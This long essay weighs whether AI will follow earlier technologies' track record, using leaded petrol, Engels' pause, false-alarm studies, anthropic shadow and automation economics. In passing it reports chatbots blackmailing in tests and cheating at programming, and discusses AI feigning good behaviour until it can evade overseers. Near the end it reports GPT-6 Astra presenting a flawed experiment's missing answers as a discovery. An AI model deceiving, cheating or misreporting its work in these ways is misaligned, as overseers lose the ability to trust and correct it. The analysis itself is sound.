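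A second difference is that AI systems can act on goals. A faulty loom stays where it is until somebody repairs it, and it doesn't resist the repair. Thompson writes that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), which Alexander helped Kokotajlo's group at the AI Futures Project write, makes a related point about security. In ordinary computer security, we assume we know which people and programs are on our side, so nobody suspects a spam filter of plotting against its user. Spy agencies can't assume this about their own staff, so they have to check loyalty as well as secure their systems. If an AI system worked against its overseers, we could no longer assume it about machines either. Having a goal wouldn't be enough to remove the assumption, since chess programs have pursued checkmate for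 decades without trying to stop anyone from shutting them down.

AI also helps build its successors, which could leave people less time to find the faults in one version before the next arrives. But computers have long helped engineers design computers, so AI's role is new only if it does enough of the work to outpace the people checking it.

Spreading as software also doesn't set AI apart from past technologies in most cases, since spreadsheets spread the same way, but it matters where a slow institution was preventing harm. The AI Futures Project contrasts hospital programs that predict sepsis with ChatGPT. A hospital that wants a sepsis program holds meetings, pays millions, connects the program to its systems and trains its doctors. Narayanan and Kapoor cite one such program, which missed two-thirds of cases, to explain why hospitals are cautious. But according to a study the AI Futures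 Project cites, 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without going through an institution. The hospital's caution therefore protects patients less than it used to, although doctors can still disregard a bad answer.

The last difference is that harm from AI might be impossible to undo. People made cars, aircraft and electricity safer by using them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, say this approach will fail for AI. In their view, developers can test their safety ideas only on systems too weak to kill us, and those ideas then have to work the first time they are used on a system that could.

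Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that there is no such sharp line between before and after. They compare AI to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not conquer the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in this middle range, where developers will be able to watch them misbehave and correct them. On their account, OpenAI has already been doing this by releasing models, noticing problems and patching them, so each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-5 followed instructions better than the last.

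Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradual progress makes little difference to the danger. They compare it to enslaving young dragons, which, however slowly they grow, "will all look at each other and nod and then roast you" once they are mature. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows anything about dragons. But the comparison does raise the disputed question of whether faults in weaker systems resemble the faults that would matter in stronger ones. If they do, trial and error still works. But if a system behaved well only because it could not yet win a conflict with people, its developers would see nothing to correct. The improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is good evidence that developers can fix ordinary faults, but much weaker evidence that they could fix this one.

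### A claim that nothing could refute

The main objection to this case is that "AI is different" can explain away any evidence. *But AI is Different* (2026), a short post by an unnamed writer on Substack and the Effective Altruism Forum, develops this objection. It starts with three historical arguments that the risk from AI is overstated, and gives the usual reply to each. The first is that we could control AI because rulers have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years. The reply is that slaves had human goals and limited power. The second is that AI may not pursue any single goal relentlessly, since humans and chimpanzees don't. The reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system would find ways to do so. The third is that AI is not yet improving itself, since no firm is dismissing its programmers to buy more computing power. The reply is that a system a little smarter than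 us would get around whatever is holding it back.

The post identifies three moves in these replies. A believer can say that the subject is superintelligence, which belongs to no class of past cases, or assume that enough intelligence overcomes any obstacle. And because nobody has specified the future system in detail, a believer can always add another difference when an argument requires it. Someone who makes all three moves cannot lose the argument, and the post says this is why people who know the same facts put the risk at anything from 1% to 50%.

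The post also gives a reason to distrust long chains of reasoning about the future. Historians have full archives and still cannot agree on what ended slavery, so argument alone is unlikely to do better with a machine that does not yet exist. The post quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the Russian revolutionaries, who argued at length about "the working class" and "the people" but missed what we now think matters for economic development, such as dispersed knowledge and voluntary exchange.

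Barnett and colleagues object more specifically to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence from chatbots. They say the two treat a chatbot's friendliness as poor evidence of its real motives, because developers trained it to seem friendly, but count it in favour of their theory when a chatbot blackmails someone in a test or cheats at programming. By that standard, Barnett and colleagues say, a co-worker who brings home-made biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

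Probability theory supports part of this complaint. If bad behaviour would make the theory more likely, good behaviour has to make it less likely, because the present estimate must equal the average of the estimates we might hold after looking, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose someone gives the theory a 20% chance, expects to see bad behaviour with a 30% chance, and would then raise the estimate to 40%. If the behaviour turns out to be good, the new estimate x has to satisfy

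0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × x = 20%,

which gives about 11%. The fall can be much smaller than the rise, and Yudkowsky and Soares do say that friendliness is weak evidence rather than none. But they can't leave the estimate where it was.

The usual reply is that some questions have no useful past cases, so one can only reason about causes. A reader who commented on *But AI is Different* thinks history is a fairly good guide to how quickly AI will spread through the economy, but a poor guide to whether it will automate all intellectual work, because nobody ever had a reason to think that electricity or television would. The reader sees no alternative to conceptual argument on whether humans might lose power altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor also write, in a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, that AI risk has "no useful reference class", and conclude that numerical estimates of it have no sound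 basis. That would apply to reassuring estimates based on past inventions as well as to alarming ones.

The AI Futures Project also offers a case in which reasoning about causes did better. In early March 2020 Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. The "growthers" saw how fast it was spreading in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. The "base-raters" thought the worst outcomes unlikely, "even if they cannot exactly say why", since most of the world does not change very quickly. The growthers were right. Like the coffee example, this is a single case that an interested party chose, and the AI Futures Project itself mentions the false alarm over Halley's Comet in 1910. But unlike the believer in the three moves, the growthers had committed themselves to a rate of spread, which a few weeks of falling case numbers would have contradicted.

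A commenter that introduced itself as an AI agent called Luci pointed out that if nobody can reason reliably about an unprecedented system, nobody can reliably declare it similar to earlier ones either. Luci also recommended caution, which follows only if caution would do less harm than it might prevent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis strikes many readers as "almost tautological", and call it "a very weak claim". Its weakness makes it both easy to accept and hard to refute.

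The two views are hard to test quickly, partly because they lead to similar expectations for the near future. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of both camps looked for short-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. This doesn't show that either camp is arguing dishonestly, since theories that predict very different long-term outcomes can agree about the next few years.

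### What a difference has to show

Lawyers have long had to decide which differences make an analogy fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from British case law. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer should have foreseen the harm, and the consumer had no chance to inspect the contents. Courts later applied the principle to engineers whose careless repairs caused a lift to collapse. They refused to apply it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he could have examined the crane and knew about its defects. Although a lift has more in common with a crane than with a bottle of ginger beer, the courts asked whether the reason for the first decision still held.

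The philosopher Paul Bartha has turned this practice into a general method. The first step is to work out what connects the known case's features to its outcome. The next is to check whether the new case lacks anything that the connection requires. Bartha calls such a lack a critical disanalogy.

The protective-mechanism test applies the same method to AI. To pass it, a critic has to describe the ability that would remove the old protection precisely enough that we could tell if AI lacked it. "Superintelligence" is not enough if it means whatever the critic needs it to mean. The critic should also name an observation that would make them give up the claim, and it has to be one that the other side expects and the critic does not. For instance, both camps in the joint statement say they would not be surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029, so that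 failure would refute neither of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor have met this requirement by agreeing that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed or stopped being useful. Amodei's claim that AI is a general substitute for human labour could meet it too. If the claim is right, employers should give AI the new tasks that appear around it as well as the old ones. It would be wrong if AI came to outperform people at most of the tasks that existed in 2026, but employers kept hiring people for newly created work, in large numbers and at rising wages, for ten years afterwards. That would be true however intelligent the systems had become.

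The claim that we get only one try is harder to test safely, but its supporters could say in advance which fixes they expect to stop working as systems grow stronger. The gap between before and after would look much narrower than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose if developers fixed a tendency to deceive in one generation and outside testers found that the fix held in several more capable ones, including systems with real opportunities to evade their overseers.

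## The case that the record is mixed

People who hold the mixed-record view dispute that earlier technologies turned out fine, a premise both camps have so far mostly left unchallenged. They think past technologies did serious harm, or that their record is reassuring only on some questions. "Fine" usually describes how the average person fared in the end. It leaves out the people who lived through the transition, and whether their suffering was necessary.

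### Engels' pause

The Industrial Revolution is the usual example of people fearing machines and later prospering from them. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) compared what British workers produced with what their wages could buy.

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in average real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

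A rise of 12% in sixty years is about 0.2% a year. From 1800 to 1830, when the famous inventions came into use, output per worker grew by about a fifth but the real wage did not grow. The gains went to the owners of businesses and machines. Profits rose from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40% by the middle of the nineteenth, while labour's share fell from about 60% to about half. Allen named the period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described the misery of the English working class.

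Over the full 120 years, output per worker grew about 2.8-fold and the real wage about 2.5-fold. An observer in 1900 could truthfully say that workers had shared in the gains. But someone who started work in 1800 and died in 1835 never saw those gains, and the averages don't show what happened to the hand-loom weavers and others whose trades disappeared.

Gregory Clark disputes these figures. He thinks wages grew faster and output more slowly, which would make workers the main beneficiaries of the Industrial Revolution. Allen finds Clark's wage and output series unconvincing and relies on older estimates.

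Why the pause ended matters more for AI than exactly how long it lasted. In Allen's account, the new technology needed a lot of capital, which pushed up profits. Capitalists invested part of those profits, and by about 1850 they had built enough factories and machines for wages to rise in step with productivity. Other historians blame the pause on bad luck, such as poor harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846.

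Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson give a more political account in *Power and Progress* (2023). They reject the idea that rising productivity raises wages by itself, which they call the "productivity bandwagon". They argue that early factory owners used machines largely to replace skilled workers and to supervise the rest more closely. Workers began to share in the gains when later technologies, such as the railways, created new kinds of work, and when trade unions and wider voting rights gave them the power to bargain.

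On Allen's account, the good outcome came when investment caught up, and workers mainly had to wait for it, though many died first. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that people had to fight for it, which would make the outcome an odd reason not to fight this time. On both accounts employers still needed workers, and critics expect AI to remove that need.

### Leaded petrol

In Allen's explanation, the pause in wage growth at least served a purpose, because the profits paid for the investment that later raised wages. A similar purpose is much harder to find for the harm from leaded petrol.

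In the early 1920s General Motors wanted an additive to stop engine "knock", which happens when fuel ignites too soon. Its chemist Thomas Midgley chose tetraethyl lead. Physicians had known since Roman times that lead damages the mind. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that warnings about the additive began before it was widely sold. In 1922 a chemistry professor told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger over busy streets. The Surgeon General asked General Motors whether it had considered this, and Midgley answered that it had, very seriously, but had not yet run any experiments.

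In October 1924 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate. Five died within days, another 35 had severe neurological symptoms, and at least six more men died at two other sites. New York State banned the sale of leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted there that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed. Frank Howard spoke for the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil had founded to make the additive. He called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether to give it up because some animals had died in some experiments.

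The conference lasted less than seven hours. A committee of scientists then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers and found no good grounds for a ban. The committee added that longer exposure might still cause chronic disease and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse", but the Public Health Service did not continue it. For the next forty years, Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the research on the additive.

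Robert Kehoe, who led that research, compared workers who handled the additive with others at the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that lead was natural and could not be very harmful. After critics objected that the whole plant was contaminated, he tested farmers in a remote village in Mexico, found lead in them, their food and their utensils, and took this as confirmation. It took until the 1960s and 1970s for independent scientists to show that people carried hundreds of times as much lead as before the Industrial Revolution, which meant that Kehoe's comparison groups were already contaminated.

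Lead damages children's brains, mostly permanently, and researchers have found no safe level of exposure. About 90% of American petrol contained it between 1930 and 1976, according to Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*. The Nation (2000) estimated that about 68 million young American children had toxic exposures to lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, reckons that removing lead from petrol took sixty years, compared with two to introduce it. When governments phased it out, the lead in children's blood fell quickly.

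Someone listing foolish technology panics in 1955 would have had good reason to include the 1925 alarm over leaded petrol. Newspapers had run headlines about "mad gas", an expert committee had cleared the product, and thirty years had passed without any visible disaster. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission had ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, on the grounds that it was entirely safe. Lists of false alarms will tend to include dangers like this one, which harm many people slowly and without an identifiable accident.

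Cars may well have done more good than harm, but that doesn't show that leaded gasoline turned out fine, because cars did not need lead. In 1921 Midgley himself drove to a meeting of engineers on a fuel blend containing 30% alcohol, which also prevented knock, and praised its "tremendous advantages". Alcohol was more expensive, and much less profitable for the companies that owned Ethyl. After they had invested in lead, Midgley and his superior denied that any alternative existed.

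### How many alarms were false

Leaded petrol is only one case, so it proves as little as coffee did for the other side. The European Environment Agency has collected many more. Its first volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), covers radiation, asbestos, the gases that damage the ozone layer and eleven other hazards. The first credible warning about asbestos dates from 1898. In every case, people failed to act on an early warning, so the volume is no more representative than a list of foolish panics. The editors knew this and had invited industry to submit cases where precaution proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones.

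In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume in 2013, Hansen and Tickner identified 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment by interviewing experts and searching the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares". They counted an alarm as false only if regulators had acted on it and scientists later became at least 67% confident that the feared risk did not exist.

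| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 |
| Alarm that regulators never acted on | 11 |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Action against one risk would create another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were about swine flu in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, the effect of irradiated food on consumers, and a disease of maize. The 28 real risks included acid rain, radon gas in houses, and lung cancer from secondhand smoke.

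Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between", but their count depends heavily on how they define a false alarm. Of the 32 cases they classed as either real or false, four were false. They left out the fears that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism and that coffee causes pancreatic cancer, because no regulator acted on either. Both belong in the count for the track-record argument, which is about alarm rather than regulation. If all eleven alarms that no regulator acted on were false, the share would rise to 15 in 43, or about a third. If every unsettled case also turned out to be false, it would be 47 in 75, or 63%.

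The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) raised a different objection to an earlier version of the review in *Regulatory False Positives*. He argued that Hansen and his colleagues labelled many highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts, or a statistical association as proof of a cause. The list gives him some support because it classes monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although food regulators generally consider it safe. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they think the differences would be too small to change the main result.

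Most of the cases came from a few books, several of them written to expose needless scares. Writers with that aim will choose their most convincing examples, yet nearly a third of the dangers they dismissed were real. The entries in any list of technology panics therefore need checking before anyone draws a conclusion from them. But the review can't be used to estimate how often warnings in general come true, because nobody chose its 88 cases at random. The agency's ignored warnings weren't a random sample either, so the relative size of the two collections proves nothing.

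The swine flu case also shows that trusting the record can cause a harmful false alarm. After an outbreak at an army base in New Jersey, American officials feared an epidemic like that of 1918. One of their reasons was that every previous new strain of flu had caused a major epidemic, though they had little understanding of why. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme after 40 million people had been vaccinated. By then doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and it was more common among the vaccinated.

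### Warnings that worked

One of the 88 supposed false alarms was the destruction of the ozone layer, which a 1994 book had dismissed. The threat came from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that Midgley invented after his work on lead. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and break down the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut CFC production, and later ended nearly all of it. The layer is slowly recovering, and most people never noticed any harm.

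Warnings of this kind are conditional. Molina and Rowland said what would happen if people kept releasing CFCs, and people stopped. The response prevented the disaster, as the software repairs before 2000 did, so anyone who judges warnings by outcome will count those that led people to prevent a disaster as mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 of 100 warnings are true and that people act in time on 30 of those 40. Only ten disasters follow, so 90% of the warnings will look false, although only 60% were false.

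Past warnings can be scored more accurately by checking whether the causal claim was true separately from whether the harm occurred. For ozone this is easy, because scientists measured the chlorine and saw the hole. For other warnings, such as those about comic books, nobody can be sure whether the response prevented anything. Checking the causal claim also keeps alarmists from taking credit for every catastrophe that fails to happen.

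A defender of the continuity view can cite the ozone story because it suggests that societies hear warnings and respond. PreventionWeb, summarising the 2013 volume, counts five cases in it where a quick response was beneficial. But this protection is unreliable. A treaty on CFCs took thirteen years, while the United States took about fifty to begin removing lead from petrol. Substitutes were available in both cases. One important difference was that independent scientists could measure the ozone layer, whereas the companies that sold lead also paid for the studies of its safety. Whether people respond in time to a warning about AI may likewise depend on who can study the systems and who pays for the work.

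### The histories nobody sees

Extinction also distorts the record, because an extinct species can't record the disaster that killed it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that we therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes large enough to prevent observers from existing, such as some asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

A toy model from an earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), shows how this could work. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe hits a planet at some point in its past, and Q the chance that observers still arise there afterwards. Suppose P is 50% and Q is 10%. Out of 1,000 planets, the catastrophe hits 500, and observers arise on 50 of those as well as on the 500 it missed. So of the 550 inhabited planets only 50, about 9%, have a catastrophe in their past. In general the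 share is

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ).

Observers who took that 9% for the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5, which the paper calls the overconfidence parameter. If nobody could survive the catastrophe (Q = 0), no inhabited planet would have one in its record, however high P was.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that this biases our estimates. Contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum had made a similar case, for instance in *Against Anthropic Shadow*. A comment on another post there, *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, illustrates the main idea with a coin of unknown bias and a tile that is more likely to be blue when the coin lands heads less often. People who see a blue tile will have had fewer heads than average, but they should still estimate the coin's bias by counting heads, because a blue tile is itself a sign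 that the coin seldom lands heads.

The same reasoning applies to the planets. Suppose we don't know whether P is 50% or 5%, and we find no catastrophe in our past. If P is 5%, observers arise on 955 planets in 1,000, and 950 of those have a clean record. If P is 50%, the figures are 550 and 500. If we consider only inhabited planets, we learn almost nothing from a clean record, because 99% of them have one in the first case and 91% in the second. But inhabited planets are also more common in the first case. Counting that as well raises the odds in favour of the lower risk by a factor of 950/500, or 1.9, the same as if we had ignored observers altogether.

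The dispute depends on whether we may treat our own existence as evidence that the world is fairly safe. *A Pin and a Balloon* defends the anthropic shadow and argues that this way of cancelling it fails. Philosophers have debated the underlying question for decades and still disagree. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) avoids the question for natural hazards by using the ages of planets. If cosmic disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the earth formed rather late. The paper concludes that such disasters strike a planet less than once in a billion years. This is reassuring about natural hazards such as vacuum decay, but it doesn't apply to dangers that people create.

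The anthropic shadow also hides very little about most inventions, because nobody thinks that the printing press, for example, came close to killing everyone. The shadow could matter for the few technologies that might have come close, and of these we know most about nuclear weapons.

The world has gone 77 years without a nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. A run that long would have been 93% likely if the chance of war were 0.1% a year, and still 46% likely if it were 1%. Even if we ignore the anthropic shadow, the record only doubles the odds in favour of 0.1% over 1%, so anyone who began by thinking 1% more plausible has little reason to change their mind.

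We learn more from near misses. In October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine near Cuba. Its captain, who thought war might have begun, reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused it.

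These episodes can support either side. An optimist may say that the safeguards held, since sensible people stood between the error and the launch, and Petrov's superiors might have doubted the satellites too. A pessimist may reply that a safeguard that depends on who is on duty is mostly luck. Deciding between them would require knowing how many independent checks were left when the error was caught, because survival alone is consistent with both views. People who study the nuclear period for guidance on AI do not treat it as a clean success. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 such works and found many cautionary lessons, such as the failure of the 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under international control.

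### Dividing the question

If different causes produced the good outcomes of the past, it is reasonable to trust the record on one question and distrust it on another, as Derek Thompson does in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026). Thompson's list of what is normal for a new technology includes financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs, and an early period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up, as in American meatpacking and coal mining. A technology can clearly follow this pattern without turning out fine. Thompson thinks the economic evidence fits the pattern so far. Growth was average, unemployment was under 5%, and jobs and pay were rising even for radiologists, whose work had seemed easy to automate.

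Thompson rejects the comparison for cyberattacks and biological weapons. He argues that AI systems develop dangerous abilities their developers did not foresee, and that governments may therefore need extraordinary powers to stop companies from selling these systems.

Kapoor and Narayanan answered in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Slow adoption supports their argument about jobs but not their argument about misuse, so Thompson can consistently accept the first and reject the second. It also means that evidence for one does little to support the other, since low unemployment doesn't show that a hospital can withstand a cyberattack.

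Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with Thompson about the remedy, and they argue from the track record of government restrictions. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later administrations undid most of the limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has been more workable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, though the effort has been enormously expensive. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such bottleneck for AI. They estimate that restrictions would delay wide access to dangerous abilities by a few months at most, and would have to become steadily harsher to achieve even that.

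They would rather strengthen the systems that attackers might target, as programmers did when they made browsers and operating systems safer after the first internet worms. But they don't claim this happens by itself. They say that in the early years of those worms, attackers had the advantage and teenagers could bring down large websites, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. They call the American government's efforts to build resilience "underwhelming". Their case for optimism about misuse therefore depends on work that governments had mostly not done as of May 2026.

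## Whether displaced workers will find new work

The track-record argument is strongest on jobs, because economists can explain in some detail what protected people in the past. Machines have been replacing workers for more than two centuries, yet most adults in rich countries still have paid work, at much higher wages than their great-grandparents earned. Machines made goods cheaper, so people bought more of them and had money left for other things. New kinds of work also appeared that people did better than machines.

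Lower prices can preserve jobs in a trade for a long time. The economist James Bessen found that power looms reduced the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth by 98% during the nineteenth century, but American mills employed about four times as many weavers in 1900 as in 1830 because cloth had become so cheap that people bought much more of it. Once people had about as much cloth as they wanted, further improvements to the loom eliminated weavers' jobs, and their children had to find other kinds of work.

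### Displacement and reinstatement

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a list of tasks, each of which falls to either people or machines. What workers earn in total is

total wages = value of output × labour's share of it.

When a machine takes over some of the tasks people do, labour's share of income falls. This is called the displacement effect. The machine also does those tasks more cheaply, which raises output. Labour's share recovers only when new tasks appear in which people have the advantage, which is called the reinstatement effect.

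Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 100 equally valuable tasks, so that labour's share of output is the share of tasks that people do.

| Stage | Tasks people do | Output | Total wages | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 80 | 1,000 | 800 | 8.00 |
| Machines take over 20 tasks | 60 | 1,100 | 660 | 6.60 |
| 15 new tasks for people replace old machine tasks | 75 | 1,100 | 825 | 8.25 |

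In the second row, output rises by 10% but wages fall by 17.5%. Without new tasks, output would have to rise by a third to bring wages back to where they were. Machines therefore hurt workers most when they replace people but barely raise output. The example assumes that buyers spend the same amount on every task. If the tasks left to people are indispensable and hard to speed up, buyers will spend a growing share of their money on them, and wages will be higher than in the table.

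Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the model to American industries and found that displacement reduced the demand for labour by about 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while reinstatement raised it by 0.47%. Over the next thirty years, displacement sped up to 0.70% a year and reinstatement slowed to 0.35%. Reinstatement, which had protected workers, was therefore weakening long before anyone used a chatbot at work. The difference between the two later rates adds up to about 10% over three decades.

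The best evidence that new work appears comes from lists of job titles. In a 2024 paper, David Autor and three colleagues compared successive editions of the US Census Bureau's catalogue and estimated that about 60% of Americans working in 2018 had jobs whose titles were new since 1940. For professionals, the figure was 74%. Some of the new jobs, such as wind turbine technician, depend on new technology, while others, such as sommelier, depend on customers having money to spend.

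Catalogues of job titles record new work imperfectly, because clerks may add a title years after the job appeared or rename an old job. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses Autor's data to calculate that titles new in the 1980s accounted for 3.8% of employment by the end of that decade, and titles new in the 1990s for 11.4% by the end of theirs. It also cites the economist Jeffrey Lin, who used different catalogues and put the shares at 8.2% and 4.4%. So we don't know whether the creation of new work sped up or slowed down in the 1990s, let alone what it is doing now.

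New work also tends to go to people other than those who lost their jobs. Between 1920 and 1940, the telephone company AT&T replaced its operators, most of them young women, with mechanical switches in over half of the American network. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross traced the women through census records. Later generations of young women were as likely to have jobs as earlier ones, because offices and restaurants were hiring. But ten years later, the operators who had been replaced were more likely to have stopped working or to be in lower-paid occupations.

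### People and horses

Amodei expects AI to be good at the new jobs as well as the old ones. If AI took over new tasks as soon as they appeared, total wages in the example would stay at 660. If people kept only ten of every hundred tasks, output would have to reach eight times its original level for them to earn as much as before.

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses. He expected the role of people in production to diminish and then disappear, as the role of horses had after the tractor arrived. The comparison is more troubling because horses had done well through earlier technological change. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee pointed out in 2015 that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, while the railway and the telegraph were spreading. Railways created work for horses, which hauled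 goods to and from the stations. Anyone who extrapolated from that record in 1900 would have predicted still more horses, but by 1960 about three million were left.

The most common objection to comparing workers with horses is that a horse can do only a few things, while people can learn. That is true, but it protects workers only while they learn new work faster than developers can train AI to do it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, bets in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that AI's economically useful abilities are growing faster than people's comparative advantages over it. Anthropic would profit if he were right, but he does identify what the two sides disagree about.

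A better objection to comparing workers with horses is that people can own property and vote. Citizens who lost their wages could still live on shares, pensions or public payments, and they could elect governments to provide such income. But weavers' children prospered because employers needed their work, whereas people who live on public payments need voters and politicians to keep supporting them, and those who own the machines may prefer to pay less.

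### A job and a living

People can have work without earning a decent living. In countries without unemployment benefits, nearly everyone works at something, often for very little, and British workers stayed employed through decades in which their wages hardly grew. People often cite comparative advantage to show that there will always be work, but the principle doesn't guarantee that the work will provide a decent living.

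Comparative advantage means that it can make sense to leave a task to someone who is worse at it, because the better performer has something more valuable to do. The economist Noah Smith has argued that this could keep people well paid even if AI is better at everything, as long as computing power is scarce. Suppose an hour of computing can produce either drug research worth $600 or 20 sets of accounts. Each set of accounts then costs $30 in lost research. A bookkeeper who takes an hour to prepare one set is much slower than the AI, but can still earn up to $30 an hour.

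But suppose data centres multiply until the best alternative use of an hour of computing is worth only $6. The bookkeeper is as skilled as ever and still has a comparative advantage in bookkeeping, but the most anyone would now pay the bookkeeper is 30 cents. Comparative advantage didn't keep horses in work either. There was always something a horse could usefully pull, but its work was no longer worth the price of its feed.

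Pascual Restrepo, who built the task model with Daron Acemoglu, reached a general version of this result in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work and that computing power keeps growing. AI then eventually does all the work that economic growth depends on, such as research and energy production. People may keep other work, such as hospitality, but their wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. Labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Workers need not be poor, because a tiny share of an enormous economy can still provide good wages, and replacing a person might take a lot of valuable computing. But economic growth alone would no longer make workers richer.

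*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, 2024) models how wages could change on the way to AGI. It ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that machines take over the simpler ones first. As they do, workers crowd into the remaining tasks, which pushes wages down. Investment raises output and makes those tasks more valuable, which pushes wages up. If there are always enough harder tasks, wages can keep rising forever. If there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, wages collapse when machines reach it, or earlier if automation moves faster than investment. Scarce land or minerals would make the fall worse, while AI that sped up invention could raise everyone's income.

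Korinek and Suh simulated full automation in twenty years and in five. In the twenty-year simulation, wages grow for a while before they collapse. Rising pay today therefore counts against the view that the collapse has already begun, but it is weak evidence about what happens later, just as the growing number of horses in 1900 was weak evidence about their future.

Some work might survive because customers want a person to do it. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, but people still pay to watch human champions. If everybody kept spending a fifth of their income on services from other people, workers would earn about a fifth of all income. With ten times the output, the 100 workers in the example would earn 2,000 in total, two and a half times what they started with. I think this preference is more likely to protect the work of musicians and nurses than that of accountants,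 whose clients mostly want the right answer.

Whether displaced workers find new work also depends on who has the money to pay them. If a few owners of data centres received most of the income, they would have to spend much of it on services provided by people, such as concerts and nursing, to keep those workers employed.

### How far substitution has come

AI cannot yet do all economically valuable work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) writes that Anthropic's newest model is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

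In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff scored the models by the standard they expect of an employee, with 100% meaning acceptable work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models averaged 65%. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment in which it allowed the models under study too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about those models.

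*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the main finding.

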